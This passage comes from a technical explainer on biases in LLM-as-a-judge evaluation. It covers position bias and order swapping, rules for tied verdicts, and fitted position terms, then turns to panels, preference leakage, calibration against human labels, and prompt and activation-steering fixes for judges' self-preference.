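An evaluator who saw only the two verdicts would record a tie, which is closer to the truth, but only by luck. Without self-preference the leanings would be 0.1 and −0.9, which also make a tie, so the position bias is hiding the self-preference. If the judge had no position bias, its own response would win in both orders. Switching to a judge with less position bias can therefore make self-preference more visible even if it is no stronger. If the self-preference term were 1.0, the leanings would be 1.1 and 0.1,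 and the judge would favour the worse response in both orders.

### Position terms in real judges

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) applied this decomposition to three judges. Each judge compared 500 responses with a reference response in both orders, giving verdicts on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. The average position term was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second response, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, which favoured the first.

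The researchers also had the judges compare a response with itself 4,000 times. Nemotron declared a tie only 42.3% of the time, and its average verdict was 0.92 toward the first place, close to the earlier estimate. DeepSeek and Qwen declared ties 95.8% and 99.6% of the time, so their average verdicts must have been within about 0.08 and 0.01 of zero. The position bias of these two judges was therefore limited almost entirely to pairs of different responses, so a single fixed position term is too simple even for one judge on one task. Swapping still works here because it only requires the term to be the same in both orders of a given pair.

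Removing the position term doesn't make the remaining preference accurate. After the swap, the correlation between the judges' preferences and reference scores from GPT-4 was 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and only 0.10 for Nemotron. In the data that Liu and colleagues analysed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was even more extreme, picking the first response more than 99% of the time. Swapping would turn nearly all of its verdicts into ties.

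Some current judges may not need the correction. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it tested, but found some in every typed decision model, a kind of judge that returns a verdict and a probability but no explanation. But in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), where judges compared edited images, Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped and only 10.5% when the same prompt was repeated. It makes sense to test a sample of pairs in both orders before judging every pair twice.

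### Rules for verdicts that disagree

| Rule | Judgments per pair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Record a tie | 2 | Pulls win rates toward 50% |
| Discard the pair | 2 | Leaves only the pairs that are easy for the judge |
| Send the pair to a person | 2, plus the person's time | Expensive if many pairs flip |
| Average the scores or probabilities | 2 | Can make a near tie look like a clear result |
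| Use one random order | 1 | Leaves individual verdicts to chance |

These rules can affect many pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, eight judges compared responses on six rubric dimensions. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent after a swap, and even the most consistent judge's rate was 24.4%.

Recording so many ties makes it hard to compare results from different judges. Suppose two judges both prefer Alder's response in 80% of the pairs they decide, but one decides 90% of all pairs and the other only 50%. If each tie counts as half a win, Alder's win rate is 77% with the first judge and 65% with the second. Gondara and colleagues counted ties this way and therefore compared win rates only within each judge.

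Discarding the tied pairs would give 80% with both judges, but that figure wouldn't describe the close pairs. Similarly, the 85% agreement between GPT-4 and experts that Zheng and colleagues reported excludes ties, including flipped verdicts, so it omits the pairs on which GPT-4 was least reliable.

The additive model supports the more lenient rule that Pombal and colleagues used, which keeps the winner from one order if the other order gives a tie. Suppose a judge declares a tie when its leaning is between −*t* and *t*. If A wins when it comes first, *d* + *b* is greater than *t*. If the judge declares a tie when A comes second, *d* − *b* is greater than −*t*. Adding the two inequalities shows that *d* is positive, so the judge would favour A without position bias. Noise can still produce the wrong winner, but the rule keeps some verdicts that a strict one would discard.

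Whether ties improve accuracy depends on the benchmark. A third study with the title *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways to reduce judges' biases, recorded a tie whenever swapping the responses changed the judge's verdict. This raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and gave three other judges small, non-significant gains. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, though, it lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 points.

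The loss of accuracy on LLMBar comes mostly from how ties are scored. One response in each pair is right, so a tie scores zero, while a forced choice on a pair whose verdict flips with the order scores half a point on average. Calling those pairs ties should therefore lower accuracy by half the flip rate, and flip rates of 6% to 26% would explain the whole loss. The correct verdicts that the rule discarded were correct only because of the order of the responses.

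The same study found that the judge's verdicts differed less often between the two orders when the prompt included both a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. This is some further evidence that a rubric can reduce flips, although the reasoning may have caused the improvement.

Asking the judge again rarely settles a pair whose verdict flips when the order is swapped. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) combined four verdicts on each pair, from two prompts in both orders. For a Gemma judge, 232 of 240 tied votes at one temperature setting arose because the judge chose the same position all four times. Repeating an identical prompt at temperature zero changed the verdict on less than 1% of pairs.

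If the correct verdict matters, a person can review the pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends either this review or recording a tie.

### An early test of balanced ordering

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) combined averaging with human review in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, one of the first studies of position bias. GPT-4 and ChatGPT compared ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second.

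One remedy is to have the judge explain its reasoning and then score both answers from 1 to 10. The judge does this several times in each order, and the answer with the higher average score wins. If being first adds half a point to a score, both answers get that half point equally often. The average also reflects the size of each lead. If A leads by one point in one order and B leads by two in the other, B wins, whereas comparing only the verdicts would give a tie.

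Three people also judged the answers, and the table shows how often each method agreed with their majority.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then explanation | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation first, six samples in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| The same, with people reviewing 20% of questions | 73.8% | 71.3% |

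With six samples either way, using both orders added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, or between one and three questions out of 80. Writing the explanation first and taking more samples helped much more. Using both orders helped little partly because the researchers had already randomised the order in the other methods, so position did not consistently favour either of the models being judged.

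Human review had a much larger effect, adding 11 to 13 points. People reviewed the questions where the judge's verdicts varied most across samples and orders. The majority of these same people also defined the right answer, so the verdicts on the reviewed questions were probably correct by definition. Even so, reviewing a random fifth of the questions would have added only about 8 points. Unstable verdicts therefore seem to be a useful sign of where the judge is wrong.

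### One random order per pair

An evaluator who only wants an overall win rate can have the model judge each pair once, in a random order. If the verdict on a pair depends on the order, each response has an even chance of winning, so the expected win rate is the same as judging both orders and counting a split verdict as half a win for each response.

For the same number of judgments, judging each pair once in a random order can be more precise than judging it in both orders. Suppose two models are equally good and swapping the order changes the judge's verdict on 30% of pairs. Judging 100 pairs in both orders gives a win rate with a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points, while judging 200 different pairs once each gives about 3.5. For equally good models, using both orders is more precise only when more than half of the verdicts change. But random ordering has this advantage only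 if more pairs are available, which they aren't on a fixed benchmark of 80 questions. Judging each pair once also can't show which verdicts are unreliable, so it is a poor choice when the individual verdicts matter, for example when they are used to pick the best response to each prompt.

The order of the responses in each comparison has to be random. Gondara and colleagues ran tournaments among the responses to each prompt and always put the response that came earlier in their list first. The list order had almost nothing to do with quality, so each position in the list should have won about 25% of the tournaments with four entrants. Instead, Nemotron picked the first response in the list 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek picked the last one 44.6% of the time. The bias added up because the first response in the list came first in every one of its comparisons and the last response always came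 second.

Randomising the order of responses helps even when a judge has little position bias, and it requires no extra calls to the judge. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) randomised the order for each call, in which a judge ranked five responses. Responses in each position received between 17.9% and 22.4% of the first places, where 20% would be neutral.

### Fitting a position term

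An evaluator can also estimate the position term from the data and subtract it. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, gives each model a score and takes the difference between two scores as the log-odds that one beats the other. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends adding terms for position and for the judge's affinity to each model:

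**log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + position term + affinity for A − affinity for B**

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace the idea of an order term to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. They also show that fitting a plain Bradley-Terry model to probabilities averaged over both orders is generally a mistake, because averaging distorts the log-odds by different amounts for large and small gaps between responses. It is better to give the model the original verdicts and the order in which the responses appeared.

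This can work even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and A before C. The log-odds are then *A* − *B* + *b*, *B* − *C* + *b* and *A* − *C* + *b*, where the capital letters stand for the models' scores. Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves *b*. This wouldn't work in BayesJudge, where each pair has its own preference term and comparisons with a third model provide no information about it. It also fails if the evaluator compares each model only with one baseline and always shows the baseline second, because every model's lead over the baseline then includes *b* and no calculation can remove it.

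*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) proposes a simpler correction that also needs only one call per pair. If a judge gives the first response an average probability of 60% over many comparisons, the evaluator can subtract the corresponding log-odds, about 0.41, from the first response's log-odds in every comparison. This assumes that the responses shown first are no better on average than those shown second.

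Adding a position term for each judge lowered the error (log loss) of Liu and colleagues' statistical model on new verdicts by 14–23% on all four of their datasets. Terms for response length and model family helped much less. On MT-Bench, the statistical model ranked Claude-v1 first without the position term and GPT-4 first with it, in line with human votes. On another dataset, the position term moved Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th out of 20 judges in sensitivity to quality. Without the term, an evaluator who dropped the three least sensitive judges would have dropped Mixtral-8x7B only because of its position bias.

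Because position bias can change with the task, as Shi and colleagues found, an evaluator should estimate the term again for each new one.

Affinity is harder to estimate than position bias because swapping the order doesn't change its sign. Liu and colleagues prove that the data sometimes can't separate affinity from quality. Suppose two models from different families are compared by two judges, one from each family, and both judges choose each model half the time. The models may be equally good and the judges fair. Or the first model may be better, with one judge biased against its own family and the other biased toward its own by just enough to hide the difference. Both explanations predict the same verdicts in every order, so more swapping wouldn't distinguish them, but adding a judge from a third family would.

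### How many orders are enough

Two responses can be shown in only two orders, but a rubric's five score descriptions can be listed in 120. Xu and colleagues tested how many of these orders an evaluator needs, using judges that scored one response at a time. They averaged ten scores per response in three ways: with the ten balanced orders from their rotation test, with ten random orders, and with the usual order repeated ten times.

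Balanced and random orders worked about equally well. Their correlations with human scores differed by no more than 0.015 in any of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Balanced orders correlated significantly better than the repeated order in eight of the 12 combinations and significantly worse in none. The improvement was largest, at 0.07 to 0.08, for judges with a fairly strong position bias, such as GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B. It was usually small or uncertain for judges with little bias.

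Using ten balanced orders improved on a single score in the usual order. The next table shows how much of that improvement smaller efforts achieved.

| What the evaluator averages | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| The usual order, ten times | 8% |
| Three different orders | 70% |
| Five different orders | 87% |
| Ten different orders | 100% |

Three to five random orders are therefore enough for most purposes. Repeating the same order helped little because the scores barely vary at a temperature of zero.

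Averaging scores over different orders can improve their correlation with human scores even if the position bias stays the same, because an averaged score has a finer scale. Similarly, raising Qwen3.5-9B's temperature increased its correlation with human scores of stories from 0.22 to 0.31 without changing its position bias. Because of this finer scale, it is harder to tell why using different orders helped. A fairer test of whether removing the bias matters would compare averaging over different orders with averaging repeats of one order at a higher temperature.

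Reordering the criteria gave similar results. Balanced orders did significantly better than the repeated order in six of 12 combinations, and random orders again did about as well as balanced ones.

An evaluator who already judges each pair in both orders could also reverse the list of criteria in the second prompt, which requires no extra judgments. Under the additive model, if moving a criterion up the list shifts the judge's leaning by a fixed amount, averaging the two results cancels that shift along with the position term. However, if the verdict flips, either the response order or the criteria order could be the cause.

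### Panels and debates

Using several judges instead of several orders reduces instability only slightly. Feng and colleagues tested two panels of three judges on SAGE. The stronger panel was Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-235B, and the weaker one was Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table compares each panel's instability with that of its most stable member.

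| Panel and answers | Best member | Panel | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, easy set | 0.072 | 0.067 | 7% |
| Stronger, hard set | 0.250 | 0.245 | 2% |
| Weaker, easy set | 0.133 | 0.116 | 13% |
| Weaker, hard set | 0.415 | 0.400 | 4% |

On the hard set, both panels were about 13% less unstable than the average of their three judges, which is the fairer comparison for an evaluator who doesn't know in advance which judge is best. But a panel needs three calls for each verdict, and the reduction was smaller than the 16.1% that Feng and colleagues achieved with self-written rubrics.

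A panel can cancel position bias only if its members' biases point in different directions. The position terms that Gondara and colleagues measured for DeepSeek, Qwen and Nemotron average close to zero (+0.08), so averaging their verdicts on the five-point scale would remove most of the bias. In a majority vote on a close pair, however, DeepSeek and Qwen would both tend to pick the second response and outvote Nemotron. Swapping the order for each judge doesn't depend on the judges' biases happening to cancel.

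Debates usually made verdicts less stable. Feng and colleagues used ChatEval, in which copies of one model play roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist and discuss the answers before deciding. With Qwen3-4B, instability rose from 0.129 to 0.334 on the easy set and from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard set. The debates were still less stable than a single judge when they reduced the number of rounds, changed a role or let the copies speak simultaneously.

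Debate appeared to reduce instability in only one case, Qwen3-30B on the hard set, where the score fell from 0.649 without a debate to 0.518 with one. But in the study's main results, the same model's instability without a debate was 0.413, and the score with a debate is about 25% higher than that.

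## Panels and calibration against self-preference

Swapping the order of two responses does not remove self-preference. To reduce it, an evaluator can use a different judge, combine several judges, correct the results with human labels, or alter the judge's prompt or internal workings.

### A judge from another family

The easiest remedy is to use a judge that wrote neither response and comes from neither model's family. In the additive model, this sets the self-preference term to zero. But developers often train their models on text written by other developers' models, so a judge may still favour a competitor's model that has learned to write like the judge.

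Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, created such relationships deliberately. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the small model Mistral-7B on each set of answers. They then compared these "students" in pairs, with the three "teachers" as judges. For each student in a pair, they calculated:

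**leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) ÷ average win rate from both teachers**

The leakage score for a pair is the average over its two students. If each student wins 62% of the comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, the score is 24%. The actual score for GPT-4o and Gemini was close to this, at 23.6%. When the students were copies of a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the score was 27.9%.

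For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero with both kinds of student. This doesn't show that the two judges were fair, because the score only measures how far two teachers disagree about their students. Teachers with the same preferences would score zero even if both overrated both students relative to a third model.

Li and colleagues also varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

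| Relationship to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself wrote the data | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote the data, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote the data, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote the data | 8.9% |
| A model from the same developer but another series wrote the data | 2.8% |

Training on the judge's text mattered much more than having the same developer, and the effect hardly weakened when it passed through an intermediate model. Choosing a judge by its developer therefore overlooks whether a model was trained on the judge's text, which is hard to check because most developers don't disclose their training data. Pombal and colleagues likewise suspect that most models are related to some degree.

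The judges didn't need to recognise their students. When asked to do so, they were right only 30% to 53% of the time, although a small text classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the responses in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. These results fit the familiarity hypothesis better than the recognition hypothesis.

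Leakage also depends on how the student learns. The leakage score was only 5.2% when students learned from the teacher's preferences between responses instead of imitating its text. When the researchers mixed the teacher's text with other training data, the score rose with the share of teacher text, and they found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

### How a vote dilutes self-preference

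A panel makes the result depend less on any one judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed combining the verdicts of several smaller judges by vote or average. They found that the panel did better than a single large judge and favoured its members' own output less.

For example, suppose five judges check whether responses pass a rubric item. Each judge wrongly passes 10% of failing responses from unrelated models, but one, Judge X, wrongly passes 40% of its own failing responses. Alone, Judge X favours itself by 30 percentage points. On a panel, a failing response from Judge X passes only if at least two other judges also pass it. The table shows how often a majority would wrongly pass a failing response if the judges' errors were independent.

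| The other four judges | Judge X's failures passed | Unrelated failures passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All miss 10% | 2.31% | 0.86% | 1.5 points |
| As above, but one is related to Judge X and misses 30% of its failures | 4.58% | 0.86% | 3.7 points |
| All miss 30% | 18.95% | 11.02% | 7.9 points |

The vote nearly eliminates the bias when the other judges are accurate and unrelated to Judge X. The remaining bias more than doubles if one of them comes from Judge X's model family, and increases about fivefold if the other judges are inaccurate. Accuracy matters more than family diversity in this example because Judge X's vote decides the result only when the others make mistakes.

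The self-preference ratio gives a misleading ranking of these panels. The inaccurate panel has the lowest ratio, 1.7, but the largest difference between the two rates. The panel with a relative has a ratio above 5, and Judge X alone has a ratio of 4. As with single judges, a panel's ratio should be reported alongside the two rates.

### A panel of five families

Pombal and colleagues tested a real panel of five judges, each from a different model family, that decided each rubric item by majority vote. The table compares each judge's self-preference ratio with the panel's ratio for that judge's responses.

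| Member | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, panel | IFEval, alone | IFEval, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On LiveCodeBench, the panel significantly lowered the ratio for every member except Qwen. No individual change on IFEval was significant. GPT-5's ratio could plausibly have changed by anything from a fall of 1.5 to a rise of 0.7, so the IFEval results are weak evidence about whether the panel works.

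A lower ratio isn't always fairer, though. Gemma was almost neutral when it judged alone, but the panel missed Gemma's failures less than half as often as it missed those of unrelated models, probably because a weaker model's bugs are easier to find. Much of GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 probably comes from its bugs being harder to find. GPT-5 has only one vote, and the other four judges come from different families, so the panel passes a failed test only when at least two of them also miss the bug.

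Judges tend to miss the same failures. Pombal and colleagues looked at rubric items that every model had failed. The right verdict on these items is always "fail", so judges can differ only by making mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, their agreement would be at chance level, which is 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.31 on IFEval, based on only 60 cases, and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, based on 1,850.

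Shared mistakes alone don't create self-preference. If all five judges missed the same tenth of every model's failures, the panel would be inaccurate but equally lenient toward every model. The ratio stays above 1 when the mistakes fall more often on one member's responses, because its failures are subtler or because the other judges share its preferences. Adding more judges with the same weakness can't correct either problem.

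The paper credits the panel's success mainly to the quality of its judges and, to a lesser extent, to the variety of model families. Its analysis doesn't support this. The researchers listed all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, but they averaged the members' individual ratios and never calculated each panel's own ratio. Panels with more accurate members had *higher* average ratios. This is unsurprising on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had by far the largest ratio. The number of families had a tiny effect on IFEval and no clear effect on LiveCodeBench. There are good theoretical reasons to want accurate judges on a panel, as the invented example shows, but this analysis can't establish how much quality or diversity helps.

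Excluding a judge only when its own responses are being graded gives the models different panels. GPT-5 rarely misses other models' failures, so every other model would be graded by a strict judge that did not grade GPT-5. It is better to use one panel for all the models and leave out any judge related to any of them.

### Acting on disagreement

Disagreement within a panel can also show which verdicts to distrust. In a method called RaRE, Liu, Harrington and colleagues had two judges use a rubric to score each response from a small model in training. If the two scores differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers gave the response the average reward of its group, so that the model learned nothing from it.

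| Reward | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Average of the two | 0.307 |
| Average, with strong disagreements dropped | 0.347 |

Averaging alone did worse than using the better judge. Dropping about 5% of the responses raised the score by four points. A different pair of judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, reached 0.364 when the researchers also gave more weight to the more confident judge.

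The gain depended heavily on the cut-off. On a smaller test set, the score was 0.314 without any dropping and 0.330 with a 30% cut-off, but 0.301 at 25% and 0.273 at 35%. A real benefit would probably not peak so sharply, so some of the gain may be luck in a single training run.

RaRE scores responses one at a time, and none of the judges in its experiments scored its own output, so it doesn't measure self-preference. Dropping responses on which judges disagree, as RaRE does, might still help, since a judge that greatly overrates its own response will often disagree with an unrelated judge. But two judges with the same bias will agree, and the overrated response will stay in the training data. The researchers also warn that this could discard cases where only one judge noticed a safety problem.

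### Correcting pass rates with expert labels

Calibration measures a judge's errors against human labels and corrects for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It uses two rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly passing responses that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of truly failing responses that it passes. The observed pass rate mixes the two:

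**observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × false-positive rate**

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

**true pass rate = (observed pass rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

The formula works if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response truly passes. Self-preference violates that assumption because the judge's false-positive rate is higher for its own responses than for other models'.

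Suppose a judge scores its own responses and an unrelated model's, and 60% of each model's responses truly pass. The judge correctly passes 90% of the responses that should pass from either model, but wrongly passes 40% of its own failures and 10% of the other model's. An evaluator who labels equal numbers of failures from both models and pools them will estimate a single false-positive rate of 25%.

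| | Judge's own responses | Unrelated model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Observed pass rate | 70% | 58% |
| Corrected with the pooled rate | 69% | 51% |
| Corrected with separate rates | 60% | 60% |

The pooled correction makes the comparison worse. It subtracts the same amount from both pass rates, which leaves the gap at 12 points, and then divides by 0.65 (0.90 − 0.25), which widens the gap to about 18 points. Only a correction that uses separate error rates for each generator (the model that writes the responses) removes the self-preference.

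Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data, though the study wasn't about self-preference. Two judges marked biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models increased these false deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers than Qwen's. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, was from the same family as Gemma 3 12B, so a judge's errors don't always favour its own family.

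Separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer but left intervals so wide that they were useless. When sensitivity is barely above the false-positive rate, the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies every uncertainty. Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++:

**estimate = human pass rate on the labelled sample + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on the full test − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample)**

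Here *λ* sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. When the judge is poor, *λ* approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity minus the false-positive rate for each model, with confidence intervals, before using one set of labels for several models. A clear difference between models is a reason not to share labels, but the lack of one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, Gemma and Qwen were practically equal and these checks looked acceptable, yet shared error rates still produced a false gap of 6 to 9 points.

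### How many labels calibration needs

Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model requires labelled responses from each. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. Narrowing the uncertainty in one pass rate to a 10-point range then takes about 200 labelled responses, even with unlimited unlabelled ones. A comparison of two models would need a set like this for each, and the difference between their pass rates would still be less certain than either rate.

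An evaluator with that many labels could estimate the pass rates from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the corrected judge to be more precise. A judge that is equally good at recognising passes and failures meets it only if it gets at least about 85% of each right. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

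The formula also works for side-by-side comparison, with "passes" replaced by "wins". Sensitivity is then how often the judge picks a response people prefer, and the false-positive rate is how often it picks one they don't. Lee and colleagues corrected GPT-4.1-mini's win rates for six models using human votes on 10% of the pairs, and the correction reduced the bias for all six. But the intervals spanned 18 to 27 points on average, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

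Li and colleagues tested whether calibration reduces preference leakage, a judge's bias toward responses from models related to it. They used human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a model related to the judge, GPT-4. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's response, minus how often it wrongly chose the other response. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples reduced this difference from 17.8 points to 7.3. Asking for reasoning first reduced it only to 15.6, and changing the prompt or paraphrasing the responses didn't help.

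Correcting a pass rate or win rate doesn't reveal which individual verdicts were wrong, so this kind of calibration can correct a leaderboard but can't determine which of two responses is better. The error rates used for the correction can also become outdated, for example if a new version of a model makes subtler mistakes.

### Learning from agreement between judges

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, try to correct self-preference without human labels. Ten models answered a set of questions and judged one another's answers, including their own. Each judge's verdicts produced Elo ratings for all ten models, and a small neural network adjusted how much each comparison changed those ratings. The network received numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it could learn to discount a verdict when the winning answer resembled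 the judge's. The researchers trained it to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average across all ten judges.

Before the correction, judges rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the average that the other judges gave them. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. Part of this narrowing comes from the method, since the network learned to move judges' ratings toward their shared average. Human preferences on 100 new questions provide a more independent test.

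| Ratings | Correlation with human preferences |
|---|---|
| One judge, uncorrected (average of ten) | 0.651 |
| One judge, corrected (average of ten) | 0.812 |
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.89 |

The correction clearly helped individual judges, but a plain average of all ten judges' ratings did better, so averaging makes more sense for anyone who can run all ten on a new set of questions. The network is more useful to someone who can run all ten during training but only one afterwards. These correlations are also fairly uncertain because they are based on only ten models.

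Judges can agree more while becoming less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed information about the judge's own answer, the judges' ratings became even more similar, but their correlation with human preferences dropped to 0.510, below the 0.651 for uncorrected ratings. They also acknowledge that their method may make a good judge slightly worse by pulling it toward the others, and that it could reinforce a bias most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

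### Changing the prompt

Yang and colleagues tested their five-criterion prompt on four judges that favoured their own responses. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but the reduction varied widely between judges. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, so the average reduction for the other three must have been less than 20%. The judges could still identify the better response when the quality gap was large. Asking for reasoning before the verdict, without the five criteria, sometimes slightly increased the bias.

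It is unclear how the prompt works. The paper describes a choice on each criterion followed by a majority vote, but the published prompt asks for a final decision "based on overall quality" and allows the judge to output only one letter. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, no separate program could have counted five votes. The experiment would be closer to a direct test of a rubric, because the ordinary prompt also asked for one letter but listed no criteria. The reduction in self-preference would be evidence that even a general rubric can weaken it in some judges, though the new prompt also told the judge to be objective, which could have contributed.

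### Changing the judge's internal activations

Activation steering changes the judge's internal activations while it runs, so it needs neither a panel nor a new prompt. *Breaking the Mirror* (Roytburg et al., 2025) reports that steering reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97%, but that some steering vectors also reversed many correct choices.

This side effect can outweigh the benefit when the judge is a strong model. Suppose the judge compares its own responses with another model's on 100 questions and deserves to win 80. Without steering, it correctly picks itself on 72 of those 80 and wrongly picks itself on 8 of the other 20, so 84 of its verdicts are right. Suppose steering then reverses all 8 undeserved wins and a quarter of the 72 deserved ones. The judge no longer wrongly favours itself, but only 74 of its verdicts are right.

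An evaluator would therefore have to test a steering vector on deserved wins as well as undeserved ones, which again requires knowing the right answers. Steering also requires access to the model's internal activations, so users of a closed model such as GPT-5 can't apply it themselves.
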